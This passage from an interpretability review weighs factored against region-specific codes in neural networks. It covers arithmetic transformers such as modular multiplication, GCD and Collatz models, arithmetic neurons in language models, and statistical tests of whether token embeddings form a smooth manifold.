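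The shares of variance provide a finer check. In J₁₅, only the code for 11 varies, and the key frequencies miss 5.7% of the variance. If the variance of this code is set at 100 units, 5.7 units are missing. J₅ adds the code for 3, whose only frequency is a key one, so 5.7 units should still be missing. The table gives the missing share as 5.0%, so the total for J₅ is about 114 units, of which the code for 3 contributes 14. J₃ instead adds the code for 5. Its missing share is 3.2%, so its total is about 178 units, of which the code for 5 contributes 78. J₁ contains all three codes, so its total should be 192 units, and the missing 5.7 units are 3.0% of that. The key frequencies should then explain 97.0% of the variance in J₁, which matches the reported figure.

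The agreement is slightly worse than the decimals suggest. By the same reasoning, nothing should be missing in J₁₁, but the table has a gap of 0.9% there, and allowing for it lowers the prediction for J₁ by about 0.4 percentage points. Even so, such a close match would be a coincidence if the code for the units were unrelated to the codes for the other classes.

### Eleven dimensions or thirty-nine

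The factored code for 165 needs 11 dimensions, eight for the waves and one for each of the three primes to mark a zero remainder. If every class had its own subspace, the five classes in the table would need 28 dimensions, J₃₃ would need another 3 and J₅₅ another 1. The centres of eight unrelated classes would add as many as 7 more, for a total of at most 39. In the factored code the centres need only three dimensions, because they lie at the corners of a box whose edges are the three markers.

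For comparison with these totals, the whole embedding needed 10.0 components on average, and never more than 11, to explain 95% of its variance. This count should be slightly below the full number of dimensions, since it leaves out the last 5% of the variance.

However, the threshold doesn't reconcile separate subspaces with the figure of 10.0. J₁, J₃ and J₅ contain 85% of the numbers and would together take up 20 dimensions. If every number contributed equally and each class spread its variance evenly, reaching 95% would take 27 dimensions, even without the class centres. The comparison is weaker because the 10.0 comes from ten training runs and the key frequencies from only one, and other runs may use more or fewer waves for 11.

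### What the regional reading can still claim

Chen and colleagues also noticed the shared frequencies. Under their *atomic factorization* hypothesis, the network builds the representations of larger classes from "atomic" parts, the cyclic groups with 2, 4 and 10 elements. In an appendix they write that the network learns the groups for the different primes independently and recombines them, which is almost the factored code that the rival explanation proposes. Yet in their abstract they suggest that the computation does not rely on a single global representation space. The two statements are compatible only if the classes share their parts but the later layers treat them differently, so the regional claim depends on routing.

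The accounts also disagree about where the parts come from. For Chen and colleagues, the parts are classes. The two-element group, for example, is the class J₅₅, which contains 55 and 110. They suspect that the network builds larger classes from smaller ones it has already learned. In the factored account, all 110 numbers that are not multiples of 3 share the code for 3 equally, so there is no reason for the network to learn 55 and 110 first. The order in which the network learns the numbers would therefore help distinguish the two accounts.

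A regional code could also share its subspaces and pass every check so far. Suppose that, in the code for 15, J₃ runs backwards around the circle, in the order 6, 3, 9, 12. Its vectors still lie in the same plane, with the same centre and variance, and each frequency only swaps with its mirror image, which is equally strong. But h now stands for the remainder 2 in J₁ and the remainder 3 in J₃, so its meaning depends on the class. The strengths of the frequencies can't show this because they leave out the phase, which is where each number sits on the circle.

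With such a code, the network would have to reverse one of the two circles before multiplying 7 by 12, which it wouldn't have to do before multiplying 7 by 2. The extra step wouldn't help with the task, so a reversed code seems unlikely, but excluding it would require measuring the phases.

The matching counts also describe only the embedding, so they don't show how the network computes. Neurons in the MLP could still combine a factored input in ways that depend on the class. The logits give some reason to suspect that the computation isn't purely prime by prime. If the key frequencies of J₁ each belong to a single prime, the scores that Chen and colleagues fitted there are sums of one term per prime. Such sums explain 95.2% of the variance for J₁₅, where only one prime matters, but 71.2% for J₁, where all three do. The remainder could come from further frequencies of the same primes or from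 terms that mix primes, and only mixed terms would be evidence against a separate computation for each prime. The number of primes doesn't fully explain the difference in fit, since J₃₃ also involves just one prime and reaches only 80.2%.

### How readily transformers learn factored codes

The arithmetic carries more weight if transformers tend to learn factored codes when they can. Shai and colleagues studied this with data for which they could calculate both the factored and the joint code in advance. Their data come from hidden processes. At each step, such a process emits a symbol and moves to a new state, and an observer sees the symbol but not the state. To predict the next symbol, the observer has to keep track of a vector η that summarises what the past reveals about the state. In the simplest case it contains the probability of each state. After the symbol x, the vector becomes

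η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that two processes with two states each run in parallel, and that they are in their first states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. A joint code stores the probabilities of all four combinations, 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18. Three of these can vary freely, since the four add up to 1. A factored code stores only 0.7 and 0.4, and loses no information as long as the joint probabilities are products of the separate ones. Shai and colleagues show that they remain products if every T⁽ˣ⁾ is a tensor product with one matrix for each process. They call such processes *conditionally independent*, and prove that a linear map then converts the joint code into the factored one without losing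 information.

Their trained transformer needed 11 dimensions for 95% of the variance, close to the 10 of the factored code. The joint code would have needed 135, and the untrained network needed about 100. A larger model with 480 dimensions, enough for the whole joint code, also learned the factored one, so a lack of space doesn't explain the result. Weight decay doesn't explain it either, since the team used none. In another experiment, each process's behaviour depended on the symbols that the earlier processes had just emitted, which made the processes correlated but still conditionally independent. The network again ended up using 10 dimensions.

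The team tested data that don't factor by replacing some tokens with random ones, at probabilities from 0.1% to 50%. A genuine token gives information about all five processes and a random one about none, but an observer can't tell which is which. This uncertainty links the observer's beliefs about the processes, and a factored code can't store those links. At every noise level, the network's representation still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it slowly expanded and the network's predictions improved.

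The preference is weaker in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. One such network used about 16 of its 64 dimensions, and the team does not settle whether the difference comes from the architecture or from how training proceeds.

In multiplication modulo 165, as in these experiments, each token is an arbitrary label for a combination, and nothing in the input marks the parts. Here the tokens are the numbers from 0 to 164, and each stands for a combination of three remainders. The multiplication table also factors exactly, so the network can use a factored code without loss. A joint code with a direction for every combination would vary in 164 dimensions, which is more than the network has, while a factored code would vary in 16. The estimate of 11 dimensions is this 16 minus the five frequencies for the prime 11 that the network doesn't use.

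But Shai and colleagues compared factored codes only with joint ones. Their result makes it more plausible that the embedding is factored, but it doesn't distinguish a factored code from a regional one with shared subspaces. Their tasks also contain nothing like zero, which determines the product's remainder whatever the other number is. They trained deeper networks to predict probabilities, whereas the multiplication network has one layer and learned exact answers from 30% of a fixed table under strong weight decay.

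Evidence from arithmetic itself is more limited. In *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) hand-built a code with a separate part for each prime and trained a classifier to use it to add numbers modulo square-free composites. Setting the part for a relevant prime to zero lowered accuracy by 60 to 92 percentage points, while removing an irrelevant prime usually made no measurable difference. This shows that a network can add with such a code, but not that it would create the parts by itself, because the researchers supplied the code and had the network process each prime separately at first. When they scrambled the features across the parts, the classifier spread the relevant information over all of them.

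Networks in a related task did find the primes without help. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), Tao, Doshi and colleagues trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number x is followed by ax + c modulo m. In the harder version, the network had to infer a, c and m from the sequence. They found that some first-layer attention heads grouped numbers by their remainders, one modulo 14, another modulo 4 and another modulo 3. They then disabled single heads by replacing their output with an average value. For the modulus 2352 = 2⁴ · 3 · 7², disabling the modulo-14 head left the network unable to predict the remainders for 7, while predictions for 2 and 3 became worse but stayed above chance. For 1800 = 2³ · 3² · 5², disabling the modulo-3 head mainly affected predictions for 3.

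These interventions show that transformers can develop parts for different primes and rely on them, though the modulo-14 head suggests that the parts needn't be fully separate. The task isn't quite the same as multiplying any two numbers, because Tao and colleagues tested the networks only on sequences that pass through all m numbers before they repeat. This requires a − 1 to be divisible by every prime factor of m, so none of those primes divides a, and the multiplier a always has an inverse modulo m.

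## Other learned tasks in which networks treat classes of input differently

The composite multiplication network answers correctly for every class of number, so evidence for regional codes has to come from its vectors and weights. In some other tasks, a network may be right about nearly all inputs of one class and wrong about nearly all inputs of another. Something in such a network must depend on the class, but not necessarily the code, since a network with a single code can also fail on a class that is rare in training or needs a harder calculation.

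### Greatest common divisors

In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, each written as a string of digits in some base. The base-10 network answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly, but always answering 1 would get about 61% right, since that share of random pairs has no common divisor except 1. Of the divisors from 1 to 100, the network got only 13 right.

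Charton found a rule that describes the answers almost completely. During training, the network acquires a list of divisors, and it answers with the largest on the list that divides both numbers. For base 10, the list contains the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. The network therefore answers 8 when the true answer is 24, 5 when it is 15, and 1 when it is 7. The base matters because a number's last digits reveal some of its divisors. In base 10, the last two digits are enough to test for 4 or 25, but not for 3. The base-11 network got only two divisors right.

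The rule sorts the pairs into classes with one answer each. In another experiment, Charton made all common divisors equally frequent in training, and the classes stayed the same while their answers changed. At one check, the base-10 network answered 1 for every pair whose true answer was 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17 or 19. At the next check, it answered 19 for about half of these pairs and 11 for most of the others, and at the third it answered 73 for all of them. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%.

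This is a clear division by class, but it isn't evidence for regional codes. All members of a class get the same answer, so the network can do the task without a code that distinguishes between those members.

The order of learning suggests that the classes share parts. In base 30, the network learned the divisor 25 together with 50, 75 and 100, later 8 together with 24, 40 and 72, and later still 27 together with 54. A single test for divisibility by 25, shared by all classes, would explain the first of these steps. With separate codes, the network would have to learn the test separately for each class. The pattern is less clear in base 1000, where the network reached 93% accuracy on the divisor 3 at epoch 193 but did not learn the multiples of 3 until about epoch 220 (an epoch is 300,000 examples). This evidence comes only from inputs and outputs, because Charton did not examine the weights.

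### Collatz sequences

In a Collatz sequence, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd one by (3n + 1)/2. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers to jump several steps ahead. Starting from an odd number n, the sequence takes k steps of the second kind until it reaches an even number, and then k′ halvings until it reaches the next odd number, which is the answer. For example, 11 leads to 17, 26 and then 13, so k is 2, k′ is 1 and the answer is 13. In general the answer is

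κ(n) = ((3/2)ᵏ · (n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′.

The number of ones at the end of n in binary is k, and Charton and Narayanan proved that the binary ending also determines k′.

| n | Binary ending of its class | k | k′ | Answer | Share of odd numbers in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 001 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1011 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 1/8 |
| 13 | 1101 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 7 | 00111 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 1/16 |

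They trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with n up to a trillion. The networks for bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy, and those for all even bases except 38 reached at least 88%. The network for base 11 reached only 37%, and the one for base 3 only 25%. Even bases are easier because a number's last digits in an even base determine part of its binary ending. In base 24, for instance, the last digit determines the remainder modulo 8.

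The low scores come from mistakes concentrated in certain classes of input. In base 11, accuracy was 99.9% for numbers with remainder 1 or 9 modulo 16, 96.6% for remainder 11, and below 1% for each of the other five odd remainders. Remainders 1, 9 and 11 make up three eighths of the odd numbers, which accounts for the 37%, and they are exactly the first two classes in the table. In every base, the networks learned the classes in the same order, and their accuracy jumped each time they learned a new one. The networks for bases 15 and 17 were both right or both wrong on 98% of test inputs.

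Nearly all the errors follow a pattern too. A network that hasn't learned a class applies the formula with values of k and k′ from a class it has learned. By the base-11 pattern, 13 would give 10 instead of 5, because the network stops after one halving. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by a small power of 2.

The network's behaviour divides sharply by class because the task requires it. The right answer is (3n + 1)/4 in the first class and (9n + 5)/8 in the second. A network could store n in one code for all inputs and change only the multiplier, or it could have a separate code for each class. Both designs would produce the same accuracies. Charton and Narayanan treated the networks as black boxes, so they can't say which one the networks use. They do note that once a network distinguishes a new class, it applies the new formula correctly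 at once, as if it already had a general template. This fits one formula with adjustable k and k′ better than a set of codes learned separately.

No one knows how the odd-base networks recognise binary endings. Charton and Narayanan also trained networks to convert numbers between bases, and only 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy, all with closely related bases such as 4 and 2. Odd-base networks that had to output only k and k′ never learned to do more than answer 1 and 1 every time. So researchers know precisely which classes the Collatz networks distinguish, but not how the networks represent them.

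When the team made large values of k as common in training as small ones, accuracy in odd bases fell to nearly zero. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for the order of learning, that networks learn classes with larger k and k′ later because those classes contain fewer numbers.

### Coloured plots in modular exponentiation

Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained transformers to compute aᵇ modulo c, for c up to 100, and examined the networks' internals as well as their answers. As in the Collatz task, accuracy rose in jumps. For the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, it climbed from about 20% to 100% within the same 25 epochs, which suggests that the network had learned something common to multiples of 23.

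Africa and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the tokens 1 to 100 to two and three dimensions, before and after the jump. They coloured the points by parity, smallest prime factor, number of divisors, remainder modulo 5, whether the number is a multiple of 23, and several other properties. Before the jump, the points formed six clusters that did not clearly match any of these properties. After it, the points lay closer to the centre, and they could not tell whether this was meaningful organisation or just compression.

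The plots don't rule out such classes either. A two-dimensional plot keeps the two directions in which the embeddings vary most and discards the other 254. A network could store parity along one of the discarded directions and still use it. The composite multiplication embedding also looked disordered until Chen and colleagues sorted the numbers by class and exponent.

In base 1000, the token for 23 can be the modulus c or the first or last three digits of a or b. The same vector is used in every role, so a property that matters only for the modulus may account for little of the variation among token vectors. Neat clumps would have been weak evidence anyway, since factored codes also produce them. With so many colourings to choose from, one might also have looked orderly by chance.

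In a separate experiment, the team replaced the activity of attention heads with activity from other questions. When aᵇ is smaller than c, the answer is aᵇ itself, and for these questions the last layer's heads were enough to match the full network's accuracy. To show that the network handles these questions differently, one would have to run the same search on questions that do need a remainder and find different heads.

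### Even and odd numbers in two dimensions

A network with only two dimensions can be plotted without projection. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained such a network, with a single attention head, on sequences of plus signs and the numbers 0 to 10. The token after each plus sign must be the most recent even number, so 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + is followed by 6. Any token may follow a number.

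In the trained network, the embeddings of the even numbers are spread out at the top of the plane, those of the odd numbers are bunched in the middle, and the plus sign is far from both. The later computation uses this separation. At a plus sign, the head gives each earlier token the score

q · W_K(x + p) / √2,

where q is the query from the plus sign, x and p are the embeddings of the earlier token and its position, and W_K is a fixed matrix. Even numbers score higher than odd ones, and later positions score higher than earlier ones, so most of the attention goes to the most recent even number. The head's output then moves the vector at the plus sign into an area of the plane where the network predicts that number.

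Mahajne and Moldwin infer this from the geometry in one training run, without interventions. Interventions matter less here than usual because, with one head and two dimensions, the plot shows the actual scores the network computes with.

But the separate areas share one code. For a given plus sign, q and W_K are fixed, so the score depends only on how far x + p lies along one direction. For every token, the position along that direction represents how suitable the token is as an answer.

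The last part of the network comes closer to treating regions differently. In the lower half of the plane, where the vectors of plus signs end up, each even number has its own area. In the upper half, where the vectors of numbers end up, the network favours no particular number. The same small shift can therefore change the prediction after a plus sign but make almost no difference after a number. Even so, the shift has no second meaning in the upper half, whereas it would in the reversed toy code.

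### Overlapping rules in language models

Language models also contain neurons that respond to classes of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that in Llama 3 8B, about 200 MLP neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands.

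Only a combination of several rules can identify the answer. The table below uses four made-up rules of these types. Each rule adds one point to every number that fits it.

| Rule for 226 − 68 | 158 | 168 | 153 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result has remainder 3 modulo 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The result has remainder 2 modulo 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
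| Total | **4** | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. Some matches may be loose, because their list of possible rules included many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and they counted a match if 60% of the prompts agreed. Their ablations are better evidence. When they switched off all neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, while accuracy on other prompts fell less. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that a prompt fits reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules.

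The 29 points show how this mechanism differs from a partition, in which each input belongs to exactly one class. If each class had its own neurons, removing them would ruin the answers in that class and leave all others intact. In the language models, a prompt fits many rules at once, and the remaining rules often still favour the right answer after one is removed. Each neuron can also serve several rules.

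One could still partition the prompts by grouping those that fit exactly the same rules, which would give 16 groups for the four rules in the table. But the network needs no separate machinery for each group, since the neurons for "the result is even" do the same job in all eight groups where the result is even. The cosets in the permutation networks overlap in the same way. A regional code would also require, for example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 when the first operand is even, and to something else when it is odd.

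Unlike in the Collatz task, wrong answers don't come from whole classes that the model has failed to learn. On average, prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong fitted more of its rule neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

The operator is a more natural place to look for regional codes, because every prompt has exactly one. On average across pairs of operators, 54% of the neurons important for either operator were important for both. A neuron in this overlap might follow one rule in addition and a different one in subtraction, so its meaning would change with the class of input.

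*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compares how three Llama 3 models handle the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. A core set of neurons was important in all three formats, and these neurons consistently followed the same types of rules in each. The types are broad, so a neuron that responded to one numerical range in symbols and another in code might still count as consistent.

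The team then looked for calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97% of those for addition and subtraction. The later parts of the model must therefore use this activity in much the same way in every format. But the copied neurons are in the layers where the answer forms, so the experiment is better evidence for a common code for results than for a common code for operands.

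Other researchers dispute whether a collection of rules is the right description, though their accounts don't divide the inputs into regions either. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), whose title refers to modules rather than remainders, describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 8B. Many neurons in these circuits show the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues described, so the rules may be pieces of a digit-by-digit method, which would resemble a factored code with a part for each digit. The paper calls these results, from a small qualitative study, preliminary.

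*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a method closer to the one that Nanda and colleagues found in their small addition network. Waves and rules are compatible. For example, a neuron that fires only at the peaks of a wave with period 5 also follows a rule about remainders modulo 5. Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier findings of such waves in language models, but regard them as only one part of the mechanism.

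## Whether token embeddings form a single smooth surface

A language model's embedding table is a much larger version of the one in the multiplication network. OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, and Mistral 7B has 32,016 tokens with 4,096 numbers each. Many analyses of language models assume the *manifold hypothesis*, that these vectors lie close to a single smooth surface with no sharp bends and far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A surface here can have any number of dimensions. If the embeddings instead form several pieces with different numbers of dimensions, those pieces could plausibly be regions with their own codes.

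### Estimating dimension from neighbour counts

A surface in 4,096 dimensions can't be seen directly, but its dimension can be estimated by counting a token's neighbours. If tokens have the same density everywhere, doubling the radius around a token doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. The count within radius r therefore grows as rᵈ, and plotting log count against log r gives a straight line with slope d. For example, a token with 20 neighbours within distance 1 and 160 within distance 2 has slope log 8 / log 2 = 3.

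The slope can also change with the radius, as the table shows for two made-up points. One is in the middle of a long strip of paper, two units wide, with 100 tokens per unit of area. The other is one unit above a large sheet of paper, on a long needle that pierces the sheet. The needle has 20 tokens per unit of length, and the sheet has 100 per unit of area.

| Radius | Neighbours, strip | Slope from previous row | Neighbours, needle | Slope from previous row |
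|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79 | | 20 | |
| 1 | 314 | 2.0 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 765 | 1.3 | 1,022 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 1,583 | 1.0 | 4,872 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 3,192 | 1.0 | 20,112 | 2.0 |

A small circle on the strip fits within its width, so the slope is 2. A larger circle extends past both edges and gains new tokens only along the strip's length, so the slope falls to 1. For a circle centred on the needle, the slope starts at 1, jumps when the circle reaches the sheet, and then settles at 2.

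Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, applied this method to GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics. For each token, they sorted the others by distance, used each neighbour's rank as a measure of volume, and fitted the slope. In GPT-2, tokens that contain a digit had a median dimension of 15.8, compared with 498 for all other tokens. A poster by Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) describes three peaks in the distribution of GPT-2's token dimensions. The lowest peak contains numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions, the middle one contains single English words, and the highest contains mostly word fragments.

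At the slope that gives a dimension of 498, a token's 1,000th neighbour is only 0.9% further away than its 10th. The estimate therefore mainly shows that a typical token's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, which would also be true of random vectors in a high-dimensional space. It doesn't mean that anyone has observed tokens filling a 498-dimensional surface.

The 2024 paper looked for "knees" in the curves, where the slope changes abruptly, and concluded that the token space is a stratified manifold. That goes beyond what the curves show. GPT-2's number tokens, for example, form a few clusters. If these are smooth pieces that never touch the rest of the vocabulary, there is no shared boundary to study.

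### A statistical test at each token

In 2025 the team replaced the visual inspection with a formal test in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, NeurIPS 2025). The test starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the test can reject. Under the simplest version, the tokens come from a manifold without edges or sharp bends, and the slope around each token stays the same as the radius grows.

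Their more permissive null hypothesis is a *smooth fibre bundle*. It has a base, which describes variation over long distances, and a fibre of the same shape at every point of the base, which describes variation over short distances. In the strip of paper, the base is the length and the fibre is the width. For tokens, one could think of the base as meaning and the fibre as noise. Robinson and colleagues prove that around any point of a fibre bundle, the slope cannot rise as the radius grows. It starts at the combined dimension of the base and fibre and later falls to the dimension of the base alone. A rise, as on the needle, therefore contradicts the hypothesis.

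The test works as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of tokens.
2. For each token, count the neighbours at every radius and estimate the slopes of the log-log curve.
3. If the slope changes significantly in either direction, reject the manifold hypothesis at this token.
4. If the slope rises significantly, also reject the fibre-bundle hypothesis. The team did this separately for smaller and larger radii.

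A change counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of so large a change under the null hypothesis, is below 0.001. Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the possible outcomes, although none of their changes is significant. The curve for # has a constant slope of about 53. The slope for ¢ changes once, near radius 3.9, which is evidence against a manifold but not against a fibre bundle. The slope for $ changes at radii 3.8 and 4.0, and the second change is also evidence against a fibre bundle.

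The rejections of the fibre-bundle hypothesis are more informative than those of the manifold hypothesis. The strip of paper is flat and smooth, but it would fail the manifold test because it has edges.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | 0.1% of tokens | Fibre bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12 | 7 |
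| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the conference abstract, Robinson and colleagues write that the models "frequently" reject the null hypothesis. But the manifold test flags only 195 of 164,543 tokens, or about 0.12%. A test with a threshold of 0.001 would flag about 0.1% of tokens by chance even if the hypothesis were true everywhere, which is why the table includes that column. How to interpret the result therefore depends on whether the published p-values already include a correction for the number of tests. If they do, all 195 tokens are real exceptions.

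If they don't, the counts by themselves mean little, but some of the individual p-values are too small to be chance. Across the four models, 18 tokens have p-values below 0.00001, where chance would produce about two. The strictest common correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of tokens in the model. After this correction, seven tokens would still be significant at the usual level of 0.05, with at least one in every model. **So the evidence against a manifold without edges or sharp bends survives even this pessimistic reading, but the evidence against a fibre bundle would come down to a single GPT-2 token, "Xan".**

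### Which tokens fail

Robinson and colleagues' description of the flagged tokens doesn't fit their own lists well. They say the flagged GPT-2 tokens can only appear at the start of a word, but only 45 of the 68 carry the note "must start a word", and we would need the share for the whole vocabulary to tell whether even that is unusual. They also say nearly all the flagged Pythia tokens are fragments or short strings with no meaning of their own, but the list includes the words "psychotic", "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman".

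Robinson and colleagues suggest that tokens with several meanings cause the irregularities, as if two surfaces met at the word they share. Their examples include "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs, and "aunder", which becomes "launder" when an "l" is added and can then apply to clothes or money. However, the tokens that violate the fibre-bundle hypothesis also include "Malaysian" and "nuance". The researchers say violations are more frequent at larger radii and see this as further support, but their own list has 13 at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

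Llemma and Mistral use the same set of tokens, so their lists of failing tokens can be compared. If a word's meanings caused its irregularity, we would expect at least some of the same words to fail in both models. No token appears on both lists, leaving aside a few characters from other scripts that the lists don't print. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the training method has a distinctive effect on the geometry. That is possible, but two lists produced by chance would also have little overlap.

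They also point out shapes in a three-dimensional plot of part of Mistral's vocabulary. The tokens "ember" and "P" seem to sit at sharp tips, and ":" and "ly" at narrow points like those between sausage links. Projecting the embeddings into three dimensions can create such shapes, just as the shadow of a smooth wire loop can cross itself where the wire doesn't.

### Other reasons for a slope to change

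A smooth surface can produce a rising slope if it comes back close to itself. Suppose a sheet of paper is folded so that its two layers lie one unit apart, each with 100 tokens per unit of area. Far from the fold, a token has 314 neighbours within distance 1. Within distance 2 it has 1,257 in its own layer and 942 in the other, so the slope between the two radii is 2.8, although each layer is flat. Robinson and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the radii in their test stay below the surface's *reach*, the largest distance for which every point within that distance of the surface has a single closest point on it. For the folded sheet, the reach is half a unit. A rejection can therefore mean either that the surface isn't smooth or that it bends so sharply that its reach is too small for the radii in the test.

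Uneven density has a similar effect. Suppose tokens lie along a straight line, with 20 per unit of length up to a distance of 1 from some token and 100 per unit beyond that. The token has 40 neighbours within distance 1 and 240 within distance 2, which gives a slope of 2.6 even though a line has only one dimension. The 2024 method assumes that tokens are spread approximately evenly, but there is no strong reason to expect this of a vocabulary. Tokens that are rare in the training text receive fewer updates, so they may end up in different places from common ones. In an early version of their 2025 paper, Robinson and colleagues themselves suggested that differences in the amount of training data might explain the boundaries they saw between high- and low-dimensional tokens in Llemma and Mistral.

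Noise matters most at small radii. The same early version gives a small-radius dimension of more than one million for Llemma, though no surface in its embedding space can have more than 4,096 dimensions. The estimate is so high because many tokens' nearest neighbours are at almost exactly the same distance, which makes the log-log curve nearly vertical. The test for a fibre bundle also requires the noise to have the same dimension around every token. Robinson and colleagues note that the hypothesis should fail if the noise differs from token to token, so a rejection at small radii may be due to noise alone and not to meaning.

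### Whether the geometry affects a model's answers

Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts mean the same thing but only one contains a flagged token, the model's response to that one will probably be less stable. They derive this prediction from the geometry and don't test it. In their poster, they add that irregular tokens may explain "glitch tokens", which make a model behave strangely.

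The derivation rests on a theorem about when irregularities in the vocabulary carry over to the output. Suppose a prompt has w tokens, each a vector of ℓ numbers, and the vocabulary lies inside a smooth surface of dimension d. The theorem then covers almost every possible transformer, provided that the number m of response tokens one records satisfies

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w.

For Mistral, ℓ is 4,096 and the small-radius estimate of d is 48, so for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, recording 24 tokens of the response is enough. For GPT-2, ℓ is 768 and the estimate of d is 389, so for a prompt of the same length the theorem would require recording more than 1,013 tokens but no more than 1,000, which is impossible. With this estimate of d, the theorem doesn't apply to GPT-2, which has 19 of the 23 violations of the fibre-bundle hypothesis, but it does apply to Pythia, which has none.

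The prediction about paraphrases also doesn't follow directly from the theorem. Under the theorem, the output preserves the shape of the token space, but a user can't move gradually through that space. Replacing one word with another is always a jump between vectors, and in GPT-2 the neighbours of tokens like # are nearly four units away. The smoothness of the imagined surface between two tokens may make little difference to such a jump.

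A companion study, *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025), tested whether the geometry can be recovered from outputs alone. The team prompted Llemma with each of its 32,016 tokens separately, clearing the context each time. For each of the first 30 positions in the response, they estimated the probabilities of the three most likely tokens. They used the resulting 90 numbers as the prompt token's new coordinates. By a similar theorem, such coordinates should preserve the original arrangement, up to stretching and bending, if their number is more than twice the dimension of a smooth surface that contains the vocabulary. The team assumed a dimension of at most 28, so 90 coordinates were more than enough.

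It then estimated dimensions from neighbour counts in the new coordinates. For most tokens, these estimates were close to the larger-radius dimensions from the embedding table, around 10. Tokens with very few neighbours in the table also had lower dimensions in the outputs, although the estimates were biased towards 10. Two other ways of recording the response gave similar results on a sample of 200 tokens. Information about the broad shape of the vocabulary thus reaches the output.

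In the embedding table, the curves for most Llemma tokens have a corner, where the slope changes between small and larger radii. In the recovered coordinates, the corner is no longer clearly visible, and the team assigned each token a single dimension. It concluded that the small-radius part is mostly noise and has less influence on the responses. The loss of the corners counts somewhat against the prediction about unstable prompts, since slope changes are the evidence that a token is irregular. But the team estimated the probabilities from repeated samples, and sampling error can also blur a corner.

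### Sorting texts among seven dictionaries

Li and Sarwate's study, mentioned earlier for its five groups of vectors, also tests for stratification, but it uses last-layer vectors that each represent a whole text. They took 500 texts from each of six collections (four of reviews, one of tweets and one of news articles). They then trained a *mixture of experts* on the vectors, a model in which several simple models each describe the input and a "gate" sets how much weight each one gets.

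Each of the seven experts was a dictionary of 32 vectors, or *atoms*, and represented a text's vector as a weighted sum of some of them. The first expert could use 8 atoms per text, the second 12, and so on up to 32. This was meant to send texts from low-dimensional regions to experts that could use few atoms, and texts from high-dimensional regions to experts that could use many.

The plots show that texts from similar collections tend to end up in the same group, more clearly in Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek model than in the older RoBERTa. Li and Sarwate judge this by eye rather than with a measure of agreement. The table below uses their results for the Llama model to check whether the experts matched the dimensions. It compares the number of directions that account for 75% of each group's variance with the average number of atoms its experts may use.

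| Group | Directions | Average number of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 18.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 13 | 17.1 |

Groups 0 and 1 differ greatly in dimension but use almost the same number of atoms. In RoBERTa, all five averages are between 19.5 and 20.7, and a gate that weighted the seven experts equally for every input would give 20. The experts therefore don't seem to specialise by dimension as intended, at least in these two models.

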